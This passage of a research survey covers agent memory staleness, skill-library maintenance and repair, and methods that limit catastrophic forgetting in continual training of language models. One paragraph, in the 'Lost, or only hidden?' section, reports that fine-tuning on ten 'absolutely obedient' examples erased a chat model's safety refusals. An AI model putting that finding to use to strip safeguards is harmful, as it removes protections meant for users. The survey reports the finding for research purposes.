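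The suppressed facts in these tests really were outdated in most cases, or the scores would have fallen. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, from November, examines what happens when the component that decides what is stale makes mistakes. The benchmark has 530 artificial questions, each with about ten records. For 204 of them, the study started with correct labels and randomly changed some. It then compared two policies with showing the model every record without labels. One policy dropped the records labeled as outdated, and the other kept them with their labels. The table shows the change in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, in percentage points:

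| Labels that were correct | Outdated records dropped | All records kept, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Dropping outdated records is clearly worthwhile when the labels are accurate, but when they are inaccurate, both dropping records and keeping them with their labels work worse than showing every record without labels. Keeping a record doesn't prevent a wrong answer if the record is labeled as one to ignore.

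The two preprints disagree less than they seem to, because both experiments removed records only from the text that the model read, not from disk. If the system wrongly suppresses a record, keeping an archive won't fix the current answer, but it lets someone correct the label before the next one. Erasing the record would make the mistake permanent. This favors keeping the archive when accurate answers are the only goal, and many developers have done so. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions TOKI, which keeps replaced facts in audit records, and APEX-MEM, which never overwrites anything and resolves changes when a question arrives.

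### The cost of retiring a true belief

The November study also compared the effects of wrongly keeping stale records and wrongly dropping current ones, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. When the researcher introduced errors at a rate of 20%, filtering still raised accuracy by 18.0 points if the errors kept stale records, but by only 4.7 points if they dropped current ones. At 40%, filtering raised accuracy by 10.7 points in the first case and lowered it by 3.3 in the second. The model can still choose the current record when a stale one is kept beside it, but not when the current record is missing.

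Even an accurate judge can retire many true beliefs, just as FAME would flag many good records. If 100 of 1,000 records are stale and the judge is right about 95% of both kinds, it retires 45 true records along with 95 stale ones. If each of those 45 supports two other beliefs, following the links puts up to 90 more good beliefs in doubt. Marking dependent beliefs for checking is therefore safer than withdrawing them automatically, at least until there is some evidence confirming the first judgment. The keep, drop or recheck rule can then help decide which ones to check.

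A system can also test whether dropping outdated records helps before relying on it. The study divided the 204 questions in half and used one half to choose, at each error rate, between dropping outdated records and showing everything. On the other half, this choice was 65.5% accurate, compared with 64.1% for always dropping and 56.9% for always showing everything. The best possible choice would have reached 66.2%. Such a test needs questions that have known answers and resemble the agent's real work.

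### When the record has to go

Privacy can also be a reason to forget. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, to have an organization erase their personal data. If a customer asks a company to erase their home address, marking it as outdated doesn't fulfill the request, because someone could still read it, steal it, or retrieve it with a question about the past.

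A "delete" command may leave the data in place. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), deleting a memory sets end dates on it but physically removes nothing, so the full history remains available. This is useful for reconstructing what an agent knew at a given time, but a company that uses such a system would need a separate way to erase the data.

The links between records also help when a customer wants their address erased. In truth maintenance, a second source for the address would be a reason to keep it, but erasure requires deleting that source too, along with any summary or lesson that repeats the address. If the system has kept its other episodes, it can use them to rewrite those lessons without the customer's data.

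*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* recommends that both keeping and deleting should be "auditable and reversible where possible". Real erasure can't be reversed, but a system can make it auditable by recording when it erased something and at whose request, without keeping a copy. This suggests giving the sales agent two separate commands. One marks "prices are in cents" as ending in week 20 and keeps it for work on old backups. The other removes a customer's address everywhere.

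## How can a routine survive when the facts inside it change?

The sales agent can mark "prices are in cents" as ending in week 20 and still send a wrong report, because its saved routine contains the instruction "divide by 100". Most of that routine is fine. The agent could repair the faulty part much more easily if it had stored the steps separately from the facts they use.

### The weekly report, rebuilt

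In week 19, a routine stored this way might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Values | Orders table: `orders_v1` (source: the database's list of tables). Price unit: cents (source: the column's description) |
| Steps | Query the week's orders. Convert the prices to dollars; if they are in cents, divide by 100. Check that the lines add up to the totals. Run the test of success. Send the report |
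| Conditions of use | Weekly sales reports. For older data, use the values that applied at the time |
| Evidence | Links to the records of weeks 1 to 19 |
| Version | 1 |
| Test of success | Revenue is within 5% of the payments that reached the bank |

(The cache step would be there too, marked as untested.)

In week 20, the query fails because `orders_v1` doesn't exist. The agent goes back to the source of that value, the list of tables, and finds `orders_v2`. The price unit describes a column in the same table, so the agent looks it up again and finds that it is now dollars. The conversion step covers only cents, so the agent adds a case that leaves dollar prices unchanged. It saves the result as version 2. The query, the checks, the recipients and the order of the steps stay the same.

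The column's description might be out of date and still give the unit as cents. The report's revenue would then be 1% of the bank payments, and the test would stop the report before the agent sent it.

Before relying on version 2, the agent also runs it on the backup of week 12, for which it already has a correct report. Version 2 passes because it still divides cents by 100. A repair that just deleted the division would get week 20 right but overstate week 12 by a factor of 100. Running a changed procedure on cases that used to work is called regression testing.

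Agents benefit from keeping procedures even when they have to work out the values again. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems. In the forecasting problems, for example, an agent could reuse its method for finding seasonal patterns, but had to measure their length again for each dataset. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their files and history than when they started fresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led by 24.0 points on average on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The saved experience mostly saved time, which is still valuable for a report that is due every Monday. (Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.)

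### When a routine applies

A routine's stated conditions of use can matter as much as its steps. In the preprint *AECG*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of agents. Their system labels each routine with the level at which it worked: planning for the whole team, coordinating one stage, or doing one agent's job. An agent may reuse a routine only at the same level. On simulated science experiments, the teams succeeded 68.2% of the time with this rule and 51.3% without it, which was worse than the 55.7% they achieved with no memory at all.

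Other systems store conditions in different forms. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), each skill includes its code, a description of when to use it, how to call it, optional preconditions and whether it has been verified. The search compares the current goal with the description, not the code. Agents can also combine pieces of several successful runs into a new skill, which they store without running it first, even though one piece may break the conditions under which another worked.

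### How existing systems store routines

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills as programs. It writes a program, runs it in the game, and revises it using error messages and a language model's judgment of whether the task is done. If the program passes, Voyager adds it to a library. Voyager therefore repairs failures while it is learning a skill, but a program that passed once may not work after the game changes.

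When Agent Workflow Memory learns while doing tasks, it builds workflows only from runs that a model judges successful, so a failed run neither adds a workflow nor corrects an existing one. ReasoningBank also learns from failures by adding written warnings to its memory, but the advice that led to the failure may remain there.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIVE* that systems like Agent Workflow Memory reuse experience as a single object, which mixes the plan with the details of a particular page. Their system, for agents that use websites, keeps two libraries. One contains advice in ordinary language, for example on when a search result already answers the question. The other contains programs that operate pages. For each operation, such as pressing the search button, a program has a list of ways to find the right element: its label, its position in the page's code, or the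 text next to it. The program tries them in order. If one stops working, the system moves it down the list or removes it, and adds any that worked in later runs, but the operation itself stays in the program. The system deletes the program only after repeated repairs have failed.

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the agent completed 45.5% of the test tasks without stored skills and 52.8% with both libraries. In a smaller test on 100 tasks, it completed 42.3% without skills, 48.0% with advice only, 47.7% with programs only and 52.3% with both. The benefits of advice and programs thus seem to add up. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that stores the same knowledge in a single library. They also didn't redesign the websites halfway through, so the results don't show how well the programs survive a change.

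*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared recent methods of producing skills on 20 tasks that depend on them. All the methods did better than having no skills, but none was best across all tasks and models, and stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. The methods helped with tasks that have a clear, reusable workflow, as the sales report does, and struggled with open-ended ones.

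### Finding the values that matter

*SoK* noted in February 2026 that systems for detecting outdated skills before they fail were largely absent. One difficulty is that a routine contains many names and numbers, and most changes to them are harmless. For example, renaming the table `orders_v1` breaks the report if the query uses that name, but not if the name appears only in a comment about the report's history.

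The preprint *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor built around this distinction. A language model lists everything outside a skill that the skill mentions, such as web addresses, software versions and settings, and marks each item as something the skill depends on or as incidental. SkillGuard then checks only the items that the skill depends on.

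In 599 test cases where nothing relevant had changed, it raised no false alarms. Simple checks of every value raised false alarms in 40% of cases. But SkillGuard also missed many real changes. With the best of five models it caught 76% of them, and with the worst 24%. In a trial on 49 real skills, 22 had become outdated. SkillGuard flagged 14, and 12 of those were among the 22. (Later review found that the other two were outdated too.)

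Fan and colleagues then tested whether a precise diagnosis makes repair easier. They gave a language model an outdated skill and one round to fix it:

| What the model received | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| "The skill is stale" | 10% |
| A plain description of the change | 60% |
| The failed assumption, where it appears, and the old and new values | 78% |

Knowing what had changed made a very large difference. The further gain from 60% to 78% wasn't statistically significant, and SkillGuard had an advantage because it wrote two versions and kept the first that passed the check. Repairs worked much better for replacing a value than for changing a method. All three attempts failed when a service's login method had changed.

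The check only tested whether the new value appeared in the repaired skill and the old one didn't. Replacing "cents" with "dollars" in the sales routine would pass, even if the routine still divided by 100.

### Updating a skill after a software release

Agents also have trouble when they know exactly what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 new releases of 57 software projects. For each one, language models wrote a set of skills explaining how to use the previous release, and an expert corrected them. Six agents received these skills and the complete list of code changes, and had to correct what was outdated while leaving the rest alone. A typical release made 92 lines of the skills wrong.

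The researchers measured what share of the outdated lines an agent changed, and what share of the lines it changed were outdated. They combined the two in an F1 score, which is high only if both shares are high. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 69.7%, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored lowest, at 29.9%.

GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but only 55.7% of its changes were to outdated lines. MiniMax-M2.5 had the opposite problem. It changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines, but 74.9% of its changes were to outdated lines. Finding the right files was only part of the difficulty. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to look at raised the average F1 score only from 32.8% to 45.0%.

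The scores probably exaggerate the harm from extra edits, since some of those edits may only have reworded a correct line. When two language models rated the finished skills, both ranked GPT-5.4 second, although it ranked third by F1. Duan and colleagues didn't test whether agents worked better with the updated skills. They also chose releases that were known to break skills, so the study doesn't show how often releases break them.

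Deleting the outdated skills and letting the agent read the new code would be simpler, but it would use many more tokens. In a separate test on ten of the projects, GPT-5.4 produced work rated 5.9 out of 10 without help, 8.7 with the skills, and 8.6 with the source code. It used about 273,000 tokens per task with the source code and 52,000 with the skills.

Separating values from steps makes only some of these updates easy. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traces the revisions of 3,159 skills in 856 software projects and finds that most revisions change a rule or a procedure. The sales agent would need this kind of revision if a manager decided that refunds should no longer count as sales, because looking up a current value would not fix the routine.

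### What caused the failure?

A routine can fail because it contains a false belief or a wrong step, because its environment changed, or by chance. The sales agent can often tell these apart by running the report again and changing one thing at a time:

| Cause | Example | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The server was briefly overloaded | Run the same version again on the same data | Keep the routine and record the failure |
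| Changed environment | The table has a new name | Run the same version on an old backup, where it still works | Look up the values again, then adapt any step that no longer fits |
| False belief | The agent misread the unit in week 1 | Look up the value again and rerun the report | Correct the value |
| Wrong step | The query leaves out Sunday's orders | The report is still wrong with correct values, even for old weeks | Repair the step |

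*CARE* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customer-service agents. Where possible, the system replays a failed case while varying the model, the written skill and the tools independently. If it can't isolate the cause, it records the cause as unknown. Otherwise the agent might learn to work around a broken tool and keep doing so after someone repairs it.

An agent may also fail to follow a good routine properly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents ignored or misapplied a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases where they had a skill. *SkillEvo* (2026) changes a skill only when a failure shows that the skill lacked some knowledge. It sets aside failures that come from missing permissions, faulty tools or an unreliable evaluation.

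In a long task, the failure may also appear far from its cause. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), one agent had to teach a robot to hang up a tool. The agent kept blaming and rewriting the final reaching movement, and the robot succeeded in only 7% of new trials. Feedback on the result of each earlier step generally made it easier to find the real mistake. The sales agent could similarly check the number of orders after the query and the average price after the conversion, as well as the final revenue.

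### How much does correct blame help?

Liu and colleagues measured how well a language model identifies the cause of an agent's failures, and how much getting the cause right matters. Their agent failed 81 of 150 website tasks. Two people classified each failure as a mistake in reasoning or a mistake in operating the page. The model agreed with them 69.1% of the time. Always answering "reasoning" would have agreed with them 58.0% of the time.

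The researchers then turned the failures into new skills. Failures of reasoning became advice, and failures of operation became programs. They varied only how the failures were sorted:

| How the failures were sorted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| By people | 54.0% |
| By the model | 49.3% |
| At random | 46.7% |
| No skills from failures | 46.0% |
| By the model, with its answers reversed | 44.7% |

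The results are in the order we would expect if identifying the cause of each failure correctly matters. But the gap between the model's sorting and no skills is only five tasks, which could be chance. The agent also seems to have repeated the same 150 tasks on which it had failed, and the gains may be smaller on new ones. Still, learning from failures helped little or not at all when the system sorted them badly.

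After a failed task, Tian and colleagues' system asks a language model twice, independently, which of the routines in use was responsible. It counts the failure against a routine only if both answers name that routine and their average confidence is at least 70%. This protects good routines, but it also makes the scores too high, because every success counts but some failures don't. If a routine succeeds 90 times in 100 and the system can explain only half of the failures, its record will show 90 successes and 5 failures, or about 95%. The two answers can also share the same mistake.

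### Why one failure isn't enough

Consider a routine that succeeds 90% of the time, with failures that are independent of each other. The probability of at least one failure in 10 runs is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

An agent that deletes a routine after its first failure would probably lose this one within ten weeks, even though nothing is wrong with the routine. If the agent had 20 such routines, only about seven would survive their first ten runs. Over a year of weekly reports, each would have a 0.4% chance of surviving.

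Several failures in a row are much stronger evidence. Suppose a broken routine still succeeds 20% of the time, and that the agent initially sees a 2% chance that the routine is broken. After $k$ failures in a row, that chance becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8^k}{0.02 \times 0.8^k + 0.98 \times 0.1^k}$$

This is 14% after one failure, 57% after two and 91% after three. The agent should look into the problem after the first failure, but has little reason to give up the routine yet. An overloaded server can cause failures on several days in a row, so repeated failures still need a diagnosis. A clear error message can justify a change sooner. If the database reports that `orders_v1` doesn't exist, one failure is enough reason to replace the table's name, but not to delete the routine.

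A long record of success can create the opposite problem by hiding a recent decline. Tian and colleagues keep two scores for each routine, both calculated with the same formula as TEPA's validity estimate. The long-term score counts all successes and failures. For the recent score, the system multiplies both counts by 0.9 before adding each new result, so old results count for less and less. After 100 successes and then three failures, the long-term score is still 96%, but the recent score has fallen from 92% to 69%. A clear gap between the two makes the routine a candidate for review.

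To test this, the researchers had a language model damage one important step or condition in each of four routines that had worked well:

| | Uses before review | Failed uses of damaged routines | Tasks completed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 3.8 | 6.4 | 64.5% |
| Long-term score only | 9.7 | 17.9 | 58.2% |
| No review | Never reviewed | 31.2 | 49.3% |

The second score led to review much sooner, but the damage was sudden and the researchers had made sure it caused failures. Slow changes in a tool, or wrong reports that produce no error message, would be harder to detect.

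New routines also need protection, since they have no record yet. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that shields new skills from removal for a while. After that, it removes a skill as harmful only when even the upper end of a confidence interval for its benefit is below zero.

### Repairing without breaking something else

A repair made in response to the latest failure can undo an earlier repair. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces a rule for reading numbers from documents through several edits. One edit made the rule keep units, as in "10 mg". A later edit made it drop units that the question already mentioned, and another changed it again for currencies. Each edit responded to a new case, and the rule did not settle.

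Tian and colleagues' system repairs a failing routine in one of two ways. If the routine fails only in particular circumstances, the system adds an exception and leaves the steps alone. If the routine fails in many circumstances, the system revises the steps. Either way, it saves the result as a new version and tests it before use. The new version must avoid the failure in every stored failed case and do no more than five percentage points worse than the old version on past successes.

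*FINSKILLOPS* (2026), which covers questions about companies' financial filings, is stricter. Every protected case that the system answered correctly before the change must still be correct afterward. It also tests the new skill on questions the skill isn't meant for, to check that it stays inactive. For example, asking the sales agent for the price of a single product shouldn't start the whole weekly routine.

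Old versions are useful even after a repair passes these tests. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), each accepted change creates a new version, and the agent can run only the latest one. Earlier versions stay on disk, so people can see what the agent was following when it made a mistake. If version 2 of the sales report were faulty, someone could also restore version 1.

Regression tests can go stale too. Suppose the sales agent's test cases include the question "Which table contains the orders?" with the answer `orders_v1`. After the migration, a correct repair would fail this test and the outdated routine would pass. So the test cases also need conditions for when they apply. The report for week 12 remains a good test as long as the agent runs it on the backup from that time.

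### Routines that run once a year

When a library is full, many systems remove what the agent uses least, which can include valuable routines like the one for the annual accounts. If that routine saves eight hours once a year, it saves about twice as much time as a shortcut that saves one minute 250 times a year.

Liu and colleagues' system deletes advice that the agent rarely uses. *SkillFlow* (2026) removes new skills that receive too little "flow", a share that its training method assigns to each skill. It created about 63 skills and ended with 11, at one point removing 14 at once. The remaining skills covered all seven kinds of task in its training. But those tasks kept coming back, so the result is little evidence of how the method would handle a task that returns after a year.

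Rarely used routines can also go unrepaired. Tian and colleagues' system first reviews routines that the agent uses often and that many later decisions depend on. This makes sense when there is time for only a few reviews, and it raised success by 4.3 percentage points compared with ranking by decline alone. But a routine that runs once a year would take almost four years to reach 3.8 uses. It would also have few past cases, and the system doesn't approve a repair unless it has both a stored failure and a past success to test against.

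The sales agent could move rare routines to an archive instead of deleting them. The archive needs little more than disk space, and the agent can search it by the conditions in which each routine applies. It could also rehearse the annual accounts on a copy of the data a few weeks before they are due, to leave time for fixes.

Some checks don't require running the routine. SkillGuard's approach can find a renamed table in a procedure that nobody has used for eleven months. If the accounts routine and the weekly report both get the table's name and the price unit from the same stored values, the correction in week 20 reaches both. The accounts routine may still need the new case for dollars in its own conversion step, so the agent should test it in week 20 instead of discovering the problem at the end of the year.

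## How can a model keep its skills while training changes its weights?

When the price unit changed in week 20, the sales agent could replace one value in a file and leave the rest of its routine alone. Suppose the company now trains a model on records of past reports so that it can produce the report without reading the file. The model's weights then hold what it learned, but they have no separate line for the unit that someone could correct. Further training can also damage the model's existing skills.

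### A network with two weights

After each example, training compares the network's answer with the desired one and calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error. These directions make up the gradient. Training then moves every weight a small step in its direction. The calculation uses only the current example, so it does not protect other answers that depend on the same weights.

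An invented network with two inputs and two weights is small enough to work out by hand:

$$\text{answer} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Both weights start at 1. The network already gives the correct outputs for two old pairs of inputs, 3 for (3, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). Now it has to learn to output 4 for (1, 1), where it currently outputs 2. Because both inputs are 1, training raises both weights equally until each is 2. The new output is then correct, but the old outputs have changed to 6 and 2.

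If the new answer is too high by $\delta$ and the step has size $\eta$, an old answer changes by

$$-\eta\,\delta\,(x_{\text{new}} \cdot x_{\text{old}})$$

The term in brackets is the overlap between the two questions, calculated by multiplying their matching inputs and adding the results. The overlap is 3 for the first old question and 1 for the second, so their answers rose by 3 and 1. With no overlap, an old answer wouldn't have changed. The same rule holds approximately for small steps in language models, with gradients in place of inputs.

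### Rehearsing old material

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Dorovatas and colleagues write that it became the dominant method in continual learning because it worked so well in experiments. If the small network is trained on both old questions alongside the new one, it answers 3.32, 1.95 and 3.05, where the right answers are 3, 1 and 4. These answers are a compromise, because no choice of the network's two weights can get all three questions right.

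Replay takes more computation as a model's past training material accumulates. If a company trains its model every month and rehearses 20% of all earlier material, the training in month 60 includes almost 12 months' worth of old material alongside one month's worth of new material. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) adds that modern language models go through several rounds of training with different aims, which makes it hard to decide what to rehearse.

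### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't need the old examples during new training. It estimates how important each weight is to the old material and adds a penalty for changing it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the new material} + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the weight's value before the new training, $F_i$ is its importance, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A weight is important if small changes to it change the old outputs a lot. In the small network, the old questions multiply the first weight by 3 and the second by 1. Squaring these gives importances of 9 and 1.

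| $\lambda$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New answer (should be 4) | Old answers (should be 3 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 and 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 3.83 | 3.55 and 2.65 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.05 | 3.32 and 1.95 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 2.20 | 3.06 and 1.18 |

With a weak penalty, the network learns most of the new answer by moving the less important weight, but with a strong penalty it learns hardly any of it. The row for $\lambda = 1$ matches replay exactly because, in a network this simple, the penalty equals the error on the old questions. In a large network, the penalty only approximates that error, and the approximation gets worse the further the weights move.

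If the network also had a third weight that affected the new answer but not the old ones, EWC would put the whole change there and leave both old answers intact. Ordinary training would still change all three weights equally. Spare capacity therefore isn't enough to prevent forgetting, because the training method also has to direct the change there.

### The older methods on a language model

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, compared these methods on a language model that they trained from scratch on invented biographies. The model first learned to answer questions about 100,000 people. They then trained it on 20,000 new people and tested it on both groups:

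| Method | Accuracy on old people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| EWC, penalty ten times as strong | 9.3% | 94.4% |
| Replay of old examples that the model generates itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the bottom layers | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

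EWC made almost no difference, and strengthening the penalty made both scores worse. Zheng and colleagues found that EWC's importance estimates didn't pick out the bottom layers (those nearest the input), where the harmful changes began. Generated examples were a poor substitute for real ones, since the model had made up nearly half of them. Freezing the bottom layers, so that training couldn't change them, was the best method that needed no old data, but replaying real examples worked far better.

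### Lost, or only hidden?

The model's accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 training steps. Zheng and colleagues doubted that so much knowledge could disappear so quickly, so they briefly trained the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Even when they did this at the end of the training on new people, the model got about 96% right. The facts were still in the weights, but the model had lost the ability to produce them in reply to a question, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

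They also report a case from safety training. Ten examples that presented the model as absolutely obedient cut the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence because the score only measures how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had simply learned to refuse everything would also score well.

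*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, an October 2026 preprint by Palit, Draye and colleagues, explains how hidden knowledge can return without retraining on it. They trained a model on two sets of facts, A and B, and then only on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Accuracy on A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation starts from the overlap between questions. Let $\alpha$ be the part of the overlap that all the questions share, and $\bar\delta$ the average error signal from the new facts. The internal state $h$ for an old fact then moves at approximately the rate

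$$\dot{h} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

which is the same for every old fact. If all the new answers are of one kind, training pushes every state toward answers of that kind, but the differences between the old facts survive. Language models also rescale their internal states to a fixed size, so a large shared push leaves less room for what is specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs that room, and training reverses the push. The old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep adding up, and these cause the slow, lasting decline.

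By this account, if every new example about prices had the answer "dollars", the sales model might briefly give "dollars" for the refunds table too, then return to the correct answer, "cents". But when Palit and colleagues used new answers that resembled both A and B, they saw only the slow decline. In a model with ordinary pretraining, old facts recovered only if the subjects of the new facts could not be used to predict their answers.

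A single test after training is hard to interpret because a skill that seems lost may return after only a few examples, and a stale belief that seems gone may reappear.

### Changing only a few parameters

Lin and colleagues tried to store new facts where they would overwrite few old ones. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each word fragment uses only a tiny fraction of the slots. Even so, training every slot that a new fact uses causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar.

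The method therefore trains only slots that the new material uses often and other text uses rarely. For slot $i$, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new material uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose there are 1,000 comparison batches. A slot that accounts for 4% of the new material's use but appears in all 1,000 batches scores $0.04 \times \ln 1 = 0$. One that accounts for 1% and appears in only nine scores $0.01 \times \ln 100.1 \approx 0.046$. The system trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

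The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured how much its F1 score fell on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct answer.

| Method | Drop in F1 on the separate questions |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Those matrices affect how the model processes every input, which may be why the model still forgot so much. With the sparse method, most inputs don't use the slots that changed.

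The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the sparse method used a simpler optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. With that optimizer, the other methods forgot less but also learned less. The plain model was also weak to begin with, scoring an F1 of about 0.14 out of 1 when training had barely changed it. The tests covered only facts, and Lin and colleagues leave skills such as coding to later work. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pretraining. It also reports minimal forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged performance on grade-school mathematics problems.

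### Learning from the model's own answers

Another way to limit forgetting is to change the training examples instead of restricting which weights can change. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with dozens of settings. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the model at its new task while barely changing its performance on these benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

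They attribute the difference to how far the new answers are from what the model would have said anyway. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \sum_y \text{new}(y)\,\ln\frac{\text{new}(y)}{\text{old}(y)}$$

For example, suppose a network is shown a handwritten 4, and any even digit counts as correct. At first it outputs "4" with a probability of 50%, "8" with 10% and "3" with 40%. Rewarding even answers eliminates "3" and scales up the other two probabilities to about 83% and 17%, so the divergence from the original probabilities is 0.51. If a supervisor instead labels the picture "8" every time, the network learns to output only "8", which is just as correct under the rule, but the divergence is 2.30.

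In a small experiment of this kind, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting when measured from old to new, and 93% when measured in the direction shown here. The size of the weight changes, weighted by importance as in EWC, accounted for only 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

Two further tests support this explanation. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes isn't why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. In the small experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers. They don't know why a larger divergence causes more forgetting, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

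Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives, and a model that has never seen the name `orders_v2` is very unlikely to guess it.

### A model that teaches itself

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and either a worked example or a text containing the answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a reply, and training adjusts its probabilities at each word fragment toward the teacher's. The model thus learns from information it didn't have before while training on its own answers.

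In a test of tool use, the model solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them when it could see a worked example. The teacher's answers also diverged less from the model's original answers (0.68) than those of a model after supervised fine-tuning did (1.26).

To test how well the model learned new facts, the researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts without mentioning them.

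| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

A model trained with self-distillation did almost as well as one with the article at hand. When the researchers taught a model three skills in a row, it retained the earlier ones under self-distillation but lost much of each skill under supervised fine-tuning once training on the next began. Self-distillation also helped preserve a model's habit of reasoning at length before it answers. Before training, this model got 31.2% of a set of medical questions right. Supervised fine-tuning on short answers shortened its replies by almost a third and lowered its accuracy to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised accuracy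 to 43.7% and kept most of the length.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its context. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, but a 7-billion one did four points better and a 14-billion one seven points better. Some forgetting remained. (*RL's Razor* and this paper have since appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, according to the references in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026).)

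### Losing the ability to learn

A network that never forgets may still become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks gradually lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, over long series of tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a small share of the least useful units new random weights, so the network always has some fresh capacity. This resembles the restarts that helped the very small network in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, but resets only a few units at a time. As with deleting rarely used routines, the risk is losing something needed only for an infrequent task, such as preparing the annual accounts.

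We can't learn much about this problem from the recent experiments on language models because they are short. The self-distillation sequence, for example, had only three skills. Zheng and colleagues did find a more immediate drawback of protection, as the model learned new facts more slowly when they froze more layers.

### Letting tasks vote

Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Dice*, try to separate what several tasks have in common from what puts them in conflict. They train a copy of the same model on each task and record how much each weight changed. For each weight, they find the direction in which most tasks changed it, discard changes in the other direction, and average the rest, giving larger changes more influence. If three tasks changed a weight by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.5, they drop the −0.5 and combine the other two into +0.21. A plain average of all three would be −0.03.

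Giving larger changes more influence probably matters little in practice. The formula gives each change a share proportional to $e$ raised to its size, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights very slightly. For changes of 0.003 and 0.001, the shares would be 50.05% and 49.95%. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed this step, but they say the updates then became too large, so the benefit may have come from averaging the changes rather than from favoring the larger ones.

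They tested the method on agents that operate phone apps, using three datasets. These are the shares of individual steps that one model got right:

| Dataset, in training order | One task after another | Agent-Dice |
|---|---|---|
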